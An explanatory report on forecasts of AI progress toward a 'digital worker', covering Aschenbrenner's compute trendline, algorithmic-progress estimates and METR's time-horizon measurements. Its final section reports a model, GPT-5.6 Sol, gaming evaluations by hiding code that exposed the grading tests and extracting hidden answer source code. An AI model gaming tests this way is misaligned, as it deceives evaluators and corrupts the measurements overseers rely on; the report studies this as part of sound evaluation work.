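# How soon could faster AI progress produce a broadly capable digital worker?

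## What is a digital worker, and what does it mean for progress to be compressed?

A digital worker is an AI system that can do most of what remote employees do, across many occupations, with about as much supervision as a human colleague needs. Remote work is a convenient benchmark because remote employees receive and deliver everything through a computer, so an AI system can do the work without a robot body. In a 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a stricter version, which he called a "drop-in remote worker", that joins a company as a new hire would, without the company rebuilding its processes.

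Software vendors use the phrase more loosely, and a product can be called a "digital worker" without being able to do nearly the range of work an employee does. Lattice, a personnel-software company, announced "digital workers" in 2024 and reportedly cancelled the feature after a backlash. The analyst firm RedMonk, which recounts the episode, points out that the label does not mean the same as "teammate" or "coworker".

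Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up so much that years of improvement arrive within months and produce a digital worker. This forecast is easy to misread because "doing the work" and "faster progress" can each mean several things.

### Models, agents and compute

A model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text and solves problems well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Training and inference both require computation, or compute. Developers use training compute before release and inference compute every time someone uses the model, with more needed when the model reasons at length before answering.

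An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or office software. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies those tools, along with memory and instructions. One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* describes a typical scaffold, Claude Cowork, from the AI company Anthropic. Cowork gives the Claude model access to a user's files and applications, connects to dozens of apps, and controls the mouse and keyboard where no connector exists.

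Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark is "saturated" once models get nearly everything right, and it can then no longer measure improvement. Scores also depend on the scaffold, meaning the software and tools through which a model works. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) found that one benchmark of freelance design projects ran some agents on a Linux desktop where Photoshop does not work, so they had to use less capable substitutes. Their low scores may reflect the limited tools as much as the model's ability.

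Effective compute measures the progress in models that comes from both more compute and better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines its growth between two models as how many times the earlier model's compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms available at the time of the earlier one, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms could match the old performance with half the compute, effective compute grew by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4. Forecasters often count this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100.

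### Finishing a task, delivering a project, holding a job

Consider an accountant who works remotely for a company with several subsidiaries.

On a Tuesday morning she receives the March bank statement and the ledger, with a request to list every mismatch between them. The task is well specified, with clear instructions, all the necessary files and an answer that someone can check. It takes about an hour and requires accuracy, some knowledge of bookkeeping and competent use of a spreadsheet. Most benchmarks consist of work like this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR's researchers rated the "messiness" of their own longer software tasks on a 16-point scale. The mean was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

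Preparing a subsidiary's annual accounts is a project made up of dozens of tasks like the reconciliation. The accountant has to put them in order, carry results from one to the next, notice when an early figure was wrong and go back, and finish with something a client would accept and pay for. Because small errors accumulate, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes the whole sequence without error only 36% of the time if nobody catches the failures. The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark with the awkward Linux desktop, is built from projects of this length, which are real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that took people an average of 29 hours. Even so, as Brand and Burnham note, the agent receives a complete brief and all the materials at the start and delivers once, without talking to the client in between.

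The accountant's job includes much that no brief contains. She decides whether to deal with the auditor's query or the late payroll first. She asks the head of sales why a contract was recorded in March when the client signed in April. By summer she knows that one subsidiary always books its freight costs a month late, and she no longer raises it. When a supplier goes bankrupt halfway through the quarter, she works out what to do and whom to tell. Nobody gives her a rule for scoring her work, and some of her mistakes surface only months later.

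A human worker can learn much of a job only by doing it. ezyang (2026), writing about coding agents, imagines a model that learns as a human engineer does, by reading code, talking to people and doing projects. Such a model would need continual learning, which means it would keep improving from experience on the job without the developer having to train it again. It would also need time, because it could get experience of releasing a feature only by releasing one, however long that takes. Colleagues might also be reluctant to answer its questions. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, observed that staff at his company dislike requests for help from a coworker's ChatGPT, even when they would gladly do the same work for the coworker.

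The definition of a digital worker includes supervision because supervision affects what an AI can do at every level. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes an Anthropic study of two million Claude transcripts from November 2025. When requests came through the programming interface, Claude succeeded on half of the tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In the chat product, it reached the same success rate on tasks estimated at about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the gap to users who correct the model as they go. The exact hours matter little, because the models are now old and Claude judged its own success. But users who steer the model through a long task are still doing part of the job, and the 19-hour figure includes their contribution.

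### Four claims about pace

People who say that AI is "accelerating" may mean any of several things. The mildest claim is that ability continues to grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor each year, which already produces large changes. A stronger claim is that the growth rate has risen once, to a new steady level. An even stronger claim is that the rate keeps rising.

The invented figures below show the difference. Each doubling in the length of task a model can finish adds ten points, so steady exponential growth adds the same number of points every year.

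| Year | Steady rate: score (gain) | Rate rises once: score (gain) | Rate keeps rising: score (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 (+10) | 110 (+10) | 110 (+10) |
| 2 | 120 (+10) | 130 (+20) | 130 (+20) |
| 3 | 130 (+10) | 150 (+20) | 170 (+40) |
| 4 | 140 (+10) | 170 (+20) | 250 (+80) |

If models can manage one-hour tasks in year 0, they reach 16-hour tasks by year 4 at the steady rate. If the rate rises once, they reach 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. If the rate doubles every year, they reach 32,768 hours, or roughly 16 working years. The last two cases give identical scores at the end of year 2, so an observer with only those scores could not tell whether the rate would stay at its new level or keep doubling.

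Real data present the same problem and are also noisy. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to records of AI performance. These included a straight line, *y = a + bt*, lines with a single break, and a hyperbola, *y = a + b/(t₀ − t)*, which goes to infinity as *t* approaches the date *t₀*. On the metrics where progress had sped up, several of the faster-than-linear curves performed well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

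Knowing why the rate of progress rose would help more than a few extra data points. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model came from an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future capabilities forward without making the next increase any easier. He also considered, but doubted, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a research feedback loop had begun, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration of the loop, an AI system that does 1% of the work of creating its successor makes little difference, but later systems might do 5%, then 50%, then all of it. Such a loop is the main reason to think the rate could keep rising.

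The fourth claim is that usefulness can jump while underlying ability rises smoothly. In the earlier example, an agent that is 95% reliable on each step completes a 20-step project 36% of the time. If its reliability on each step improves to 99%, the completion rate rises to 82%, and at 99.9% it reaches 98%. The accountant who had to redo most of the agent's projects can now just check a sample of them. To her, a digital worker may seem to have appeared suddenly, even though the agent's reliability on each step rose by less than five percentage points. A new scaffold can have a similar effect, for instance by giving a capable model access to the ledger for the first time.

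### Acceleration is different from uplift

Progress is compressed when it takes less time than it would have at an earlier pace. The acceleration factor is the number of years of progress, at a stated earlier pace, that now happen in one calendar year. At a factor of 3, a year of progress at the earlier pace takes four months. METR's pilot survey made this precise by asking forecasters whether effective compute would grow by as large a multiple in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In the table's column for a rate that keeps rising, the factor reaches 8 in year 4, when a year of progress at the original pace takes about six and a half weeks. Fitting five years of progress into six months would require a factor of 10.

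An acceleration factor depends on the baseline used for comparison. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is an acceleration factor of about 2. It would be smaller against a faster baseline, and METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

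In informal polls during the same investigation, Anthropic employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would have been without AI. This ratio, which can describe a person or a team, is called uplift. METR gave the estimates very little weight, partly because employees had put little effort into them and partly because one person's gain is not the whole company's, so the laboratory would not be 12 times faster even if the figure were accurate.

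Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, which some colleagues dispute, works through the arithmetic. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa treats research output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussion, with each weighted by the share of time it took before AI:

*research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)*

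If coding took up half of researchers' time (*β* = 0.5) and AI gave no help with the rest of their work, producing eight times as much code would yield an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. A laboratory also needs compute to run its experiments, and speeding up its researchers does not give it more chips. Kwa uses a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, that the pace of research varies with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, the uplift falls from 2.8 to about 1.8.

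An eightfold gain in code therefore less than doubles the pace of research, and the speed-up may be smaller still because AI-written code can be wordier than human code. One rough correction that Kwa considers reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4, and the same two formulas then give an uplift of 2.1 and a research speed-up of 1.5. The exponents are guesses, but as long as some of the work stays slow, it is hard to see how research could speed up as much as coding. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) supposed that AI made coding 100 times faster but estimated only about a fivefold gain in overall progress, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and debate what to run next. They have since replaced that forecast with a model that predicts smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated.

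Their fivefold gain compares research with AI to research without it over the same period, whereas an acceleration factor compares the present pace of progress to an earlier one. The two measures can differ. If AI doubled the pace of research just as other sources of progress ran out, a laboratory might progress no faster than it had the year before.

### From faster research to a usable worker

The forecast that a digital worker will arrive suddenly depends on four conditions. Existing trends in AI capability must continue or steepen. AI must also speed up AI research significantly, even with limited compute and slow experiments. The gains must then extend to ordinary jobs, and firms must be able to use the resulting systems. The research speed-up mainly affects the timing, since steady progress might still produce a digital worker later without it.

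Evidence for the early conditions does not necessarily apply to the later ones. METR's finding of a near-doubling at Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, and the metrics on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models intensively. A computer cannot check the accountant's question to the head of sales in the same way. The parts of a job that AI does not improve also limit the overall gain, in an office as in a laboratory. Anthropic had estimated that broad AI adoption could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. In the study that The Decoder describes, it cut that estimate to 1.0–1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks, and to 0.6–0.8 after allowing for essential tasks that AI could not speed up.

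Companies may hesitate to give work to AI agents even when the agents can do it. When Mythos reached the upper end of METR's range of task lengths in May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argued that a new autonomy record would not by itself persuade companies to hand over the work. Before letting an agent close the books, an employer must give it access to the accounts, decide who checks its entries, and decide who is responsible for errors.

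## How does the original trendline argument reach a remote worker by 2027?

The idea of a drop-in remote worker comes from a trendline argument in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher, and he expected that such systems could automate nearly every remote job. He published the essay in June 2024, when GPT-4 was just over a year old and some commentators thought progress had stalled.

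He estimated how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separated GPT-2, a 2019 model, from GPT-4, and how many more developers would add by the end of 2027. He reasoned that if the two amounts were about equal, the next jump in ability should be about as large as the last one. He then added "unhobbling", his term for changes, such as tool use or longer reasoning, that let a model use abilities it already has. In his account, effective compute makes a model clever enough for the job, and unhobbling turns it from a chatbot into something like a colleague.

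### The count

GPT-2 could write a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five. GPT-4 could write and debug code, and it outscored most high-school students on standard exams. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler.

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Using Epoch AI's estimates, Aschenbrenner wrote that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He estimated the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and added another 1 to 2 orders of magnitude for better algorithms.

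| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | Raw model to chatbot (no number) | Chatbot to agent and drop-in remote worker (no number) |

The ranges add up, but the best guess of 5 orders of magnitude is a little high. The essay's front page gives the trends as about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms, which makes 4 over four years. If algorithms supply 2 of the 5 that Aschenbrenner forecast, compute has to supply 3, which he thought would take a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He considered 2 orders of magnitude of extra compute "very likely" and 3 only "plausible", and his table of future clusters reaches the third in about 2028.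 Most of the gap closes if the count starts in 2022, when OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4, because that leaves at least five years rather than four.

A second jump of the same size would also have to come less from compute and more from algorithms than the first did. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, compute grew by almost an order of magnitude a year, twice the long-run trend. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a one-off move from a small experiment to an entire data centre.

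### Training compute since GPT-4

The forecast has held up well for the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Compute therefore grew 25-fold, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, in 2.3 years. At that rate, the largest training run would use about 2.9 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 by the end of 2027, near the top of Aschenbrenner's range.

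However, the largest models were not always the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier GPT generation, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

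The reason was a cheaper way to improve models. Developers first pre-train a model on a vast body of text and then post-train it, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then introduced reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI illustrates the savings with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform equally well. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not yet have the data or experimental results to apply the techniques at GPT-4.5's scale, so it used them on a smaller model.

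Extra pre-training still appeared to improve models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with compute, and GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, matched or beat that trend. OpenAI also remained interested in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, it spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments, which do not count towards any model's final training run.

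Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to resume because post-training was growing too fast to stay a small share of the total for much more than a year. Outsiders have no compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so they cannot tell whether growth resumed.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Aschenbrenner's best data on algorithms came from image recognition, where researchers had published their methods for a decade. He cited Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, for a trend of about half an order of magnitude a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell roughly threefold each year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* gives Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 0.78. The choice of target score matters much more than this difference. Erdil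 and Besiroglu showed that another team's estimate could vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the target, because older models could reach an easy target with a little more compute.

For language models, Aschenbrenner relied on a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which also found a threefold annual reduction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about threefold that another team derived from falling prices.

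Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold with their main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got 16-fold or about 60-fold from the same data, depending on how he averaged it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's review of this literature, gives its author's best guess as tenfold.

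| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Orders of magnitude in four years | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) | 1.9 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (2–50×) | 3.1 | Mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | 4.0 | All training |
| Scher | 16× or 60× | 4.8 or 7.1 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

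The largest figures measure something different from Aschenbrenner's. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level on a composite of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the successive models that had reached it with the least compute. Followers can move fast because they can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. But the laboratory that builds the first digital worker will have no better model to copy, so the figure of 60-fold a year does not belong in Aschenbrenner's count, where it would give 7 orders of magnitude from algorithms alone.

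Scher's method is also sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that one comparison implies a 240-million-fold improvement. A commenter on Scher's post suspected that two unusually inefficient models had driven his result. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the commenter dropped that objection. The two then separately forecast how far the compute needed to match one model would fall over the following year. Their forecasts were fairly close, at about 20-fold and 13-fold.

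Ho and colleagues tried to isolate progress at the frontier by excluding models they knew were distilled. They estimated how much performance rises with compute within a family of models, then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms. This avoids some of the problems with catch-up, but Scher points out that the key relationship between compute and performance is estimated from just 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. When Ho and colleagues tried a direct comparison like Scher's, their estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and they judged the method "quite unreliable".

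Adding gains from compute and algorithms together, as Aschenbrenner does, may also attribute to algorithms some progress that depends on compute. Epoch AI describes experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold, although the researchers ran no experiment above 10¹⁸. If the pattern holds, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ideas that help more as models grow. A slowdown in compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress too, so both parts of Aschenbrenner's total would fall short.

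Better training data could account for much of the rest, and it would explain why models kept improving when training compute was growing slowly. Either way, Aschenbrenner's threefold rate looks cautious next to the later estimates. But replacing it with tenfold and leaving everything else in his argument unchanged would count some post-training gains twice, because the tenfold guess includes post-training and he already counted some of it as unhobbling.

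### From chatbot to colleague

Early language models had to answer hard mathematics problems without writing out any working. Aschenbrenner estimates that asking them to show their steps, known as chain-of-thought prompting, was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning. Scaffolds also helped, with GPT-4 solving about 2% of the real software problems in SWE-bench by itself and 14–23% inside a coding agent called Devin. On METR's agent tasks, the success rate rose from 5% for the raw GPT-4 model to 20% for the version OpenAI released, and then to nearly 40% with further post-training and better tools.

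Aschenbrenner thought a drop-in remote worker would need more improvements of the same kind, starting with a way to learn about the company it works for. He compared GPT-4 to a bright new employee five minutes after arriving, who hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. Models that could take in very long documents might solve this problem. They would also need to operate a computer as a person does, so that they could join calls, send messages and use the company's software.

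Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens, and he judged that GPT-4 could think coherently for only hundreds. In the board game Hex, using about 16 times as much compute during play could replace a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. He suggested that if language models behaved similarly, letting them think 10,000 times as long might improve them about as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

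This part of the essay has held up well. The first reasoning models appeared within months of its publication, and they came from the kind of extra training it described. Agents can now control a mouse and keyboard, as Claude Cowork does. Settling into a job has proved harder because it requires continual learning, which was still hypothetical when ezyang wrote about it in 2026.

### Would a second jump produce an employee?

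The obvious weakness in the argument is that unhobbling has no unit of measurement. Aschenbrenner's straight lines describe effective compute, but the change from chatbot to remote worker depends largely on improvements that he could not plot. He admitted that these were hard to quantify but argued that their effect was at least roughly comparable to that of compute and algorithms. He cited an Epoch AI survey which found that techniques such as tool use typically gave the same gain on many benchmarks as 5 to 30 times more compute. The survey is good evidence that past improvements mattered, but it doesn't show how many more a model needs before it can do a job, or how long the last one will take. His list of missing abilities is at least specific enough to check, so the forecast can still be proved wrong.

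The school comparison has a related problem. A teenager with GPT-4's exam results could also spend a summer in the accountant's office, learn which suppliers send their invoices late, and remember it the next day. Exam results help employers judge people because people who pass usually have these other abilities too, but a model can pass without them. Aschenbrenner accepted that the comparison was flawed and GPT-4's abilities uneven, but he thought the raw intelligence was mostly present and that obvious handicaps were holding it back. If he was right, when a model becomes employable depends on how quickly developers remove the handicaps, and exam results are of little use in predicting the date. His remark that AI was developing three times as fast as a child wrongly treats school years as a unit of measurement.

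Even if developers increase effective compute by another 5 orders of magnitude, the increase may not be as useful as the last one. Aschenbrenner pointed out that performance on practical tests, and not just on predicting text, had improved predictably with compute, and GPT-4.5's benchmark results fit that pattern. But coding was one of the main jobs OpenAI's customers wanted done, and Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that he thinks the company found GPT-4.5 worse at it than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. An equal increase in effective compute after a disappointing model could still produce a much more useful one, since a small gain in reliability can suddenly make an agent worth using for long projects.

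Getting from an automated AI researcher to an automated accountant also takes a further step. Aschenbrenner said plainly that the systems of 2027 would be able to do basically all remote jobs, but he defined the AI researcher milestone most carefully. He expected automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and to remove whatever obstacles still kept AI from doing other work. Someone who doubts that acceleration could accept his trendline and still expect accountants to keep their jobs for much longer than researchers.

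### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's most serious concern was a shortage of data. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contained about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", but guessed that laboratories would spend billions of dollars finding a way round the shortage. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are paying billions for data, including simulated tasks for models to practise on. Models have continued to improve, though a shortage of good practice tasks could still slow their progress.

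He was right about the general direction. Developers turned chatbots into agents that reason at length and use computers, and the largest training runs grew about as fast as he expected. He was less right about how the best models would improve. For more than two years after GPT-4, they used only a little more training compute, and much of their improvement came from post-training and better data. His forecast of effective compute may still prove correct, because faster algorithmic progress could make up for the missing compute, but nobody outside the laboratories can calculate the total for 2026.

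The trendline puts the remote worker at the end of 2027. A delay of a year or two would not refute the argument, since Aschenbrenner thought human-level AI would most likely arrive somewhat later in the decade and warned that his error bars were large. A ten-year delay would be more damaging, because he expected progress to slow sharply in the early 2030s, once training clusters approached a trillion dollars in cost, chip designers had used up the easy gains from specialisation, and most of the available scientific talent was already working on AI. If the present build-up fails to produce human-level AI, he wrote, it "might be a long way out".

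## Have the measured trends in AI capability sped up?

Aschenbrenner's trendline tracks what developers put into their models, and outsiders cannot fully count those inputs for 2026. Measuring what the models can do is more direct, and two data series go back far enough to show a change of pace. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, and Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. It is harder to tell whether they are still accelerating, partly because METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well.

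### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

METR first works out how long each task takes a skilled person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. When several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, successful attempts of two and eight hours give a task length of √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, rather than the ordinary average of five. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher usually estimates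 the task length.

METR then puts a model in a scaffold and runs it on every task, typically six to eight times. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and people review any runs that look like cheating, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Models usually pass short tasks and fail long ones, so METR assumes that the chance of success *p* falls with the task's length *t* in this way:

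*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

It adjusts *h* and *β* for each model until the curve matches that model's results as closely as possible. The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than *h*.

For example, if *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 2/3, the 80% horizon is an eighth of *h*, or 1.5 hours. The curve predicts 84% success on a one-hour task and 39% on a 24-hour task. These invented values of *h* and *β* reproduce the two horizons METR gave for the best public models in early 2026.

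The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success at the horizon is even only on average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

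### From three minutes to sixteen hours

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of most of the leading models with its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The table combines those values with two later ones. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

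| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
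| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. In January, the estimate was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

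Some of the apparent speed-up came from a change of tasks. METR's new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. The new tasks cannot explain the whole speed-up, because the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days even on the older suite, far below the long-run figure of 196 days. The new tasks also make the speed-up look more certain. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with a 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure. On the new suite, the interval is 107 to 161 days.

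Critics argue that METR uses too few tasks to support such precise trends. *How to game the METR plot* objects that much of the measured progress in 2025 depended on only 14 tasks. In the original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks lasting one to two hours and none of its attempts at tasks lasting two to four hours. METR had to fit one curve to both results, which put the model's horizon at 59 minutes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

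Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, answered some of the criticism in a note for METR (2026). He argued that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any one model's horizon. The tasks in the original suite differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so getting some of the times wrong hardly changes the slope. He was less sure about the recent speed-up. As his colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out, most of the long tasks have no measured human completion times. If METR consistently overestimated or underestimated their length, it could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

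METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the dataset listed 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version. Errors like this have little effect on a trend that began with tasks lasting seconds, but they could greatly affect a comparison between 2024 and 2026.

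### Why results above 16 hours are unreliable

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and the best models now complete some of the hardest. Lee points out that this makes it hard to put an upper limit on Opus 4.6's ability, and that its apparent leap over earlier models could be a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

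Near this limit, small choices in the analysis have large effects. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a mistaken penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and gives a longer horizon. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The January doubling times and the table's values up to Opus 4.5 predate this correction.

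Alexander Barry, who explained the mistake for METR (2026), also tested how much other choices matter. In one test, he changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. This happened because removing a few failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

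Barry then left out the tasks that METR has published, about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done exceptionally well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably exaggerate the longest horizons too. Barry's rough correction would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. He thinks the choice of tasks matters more than all the choices in the analysis.

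Cheating causes an even larger problem. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. On some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to mark it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

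| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

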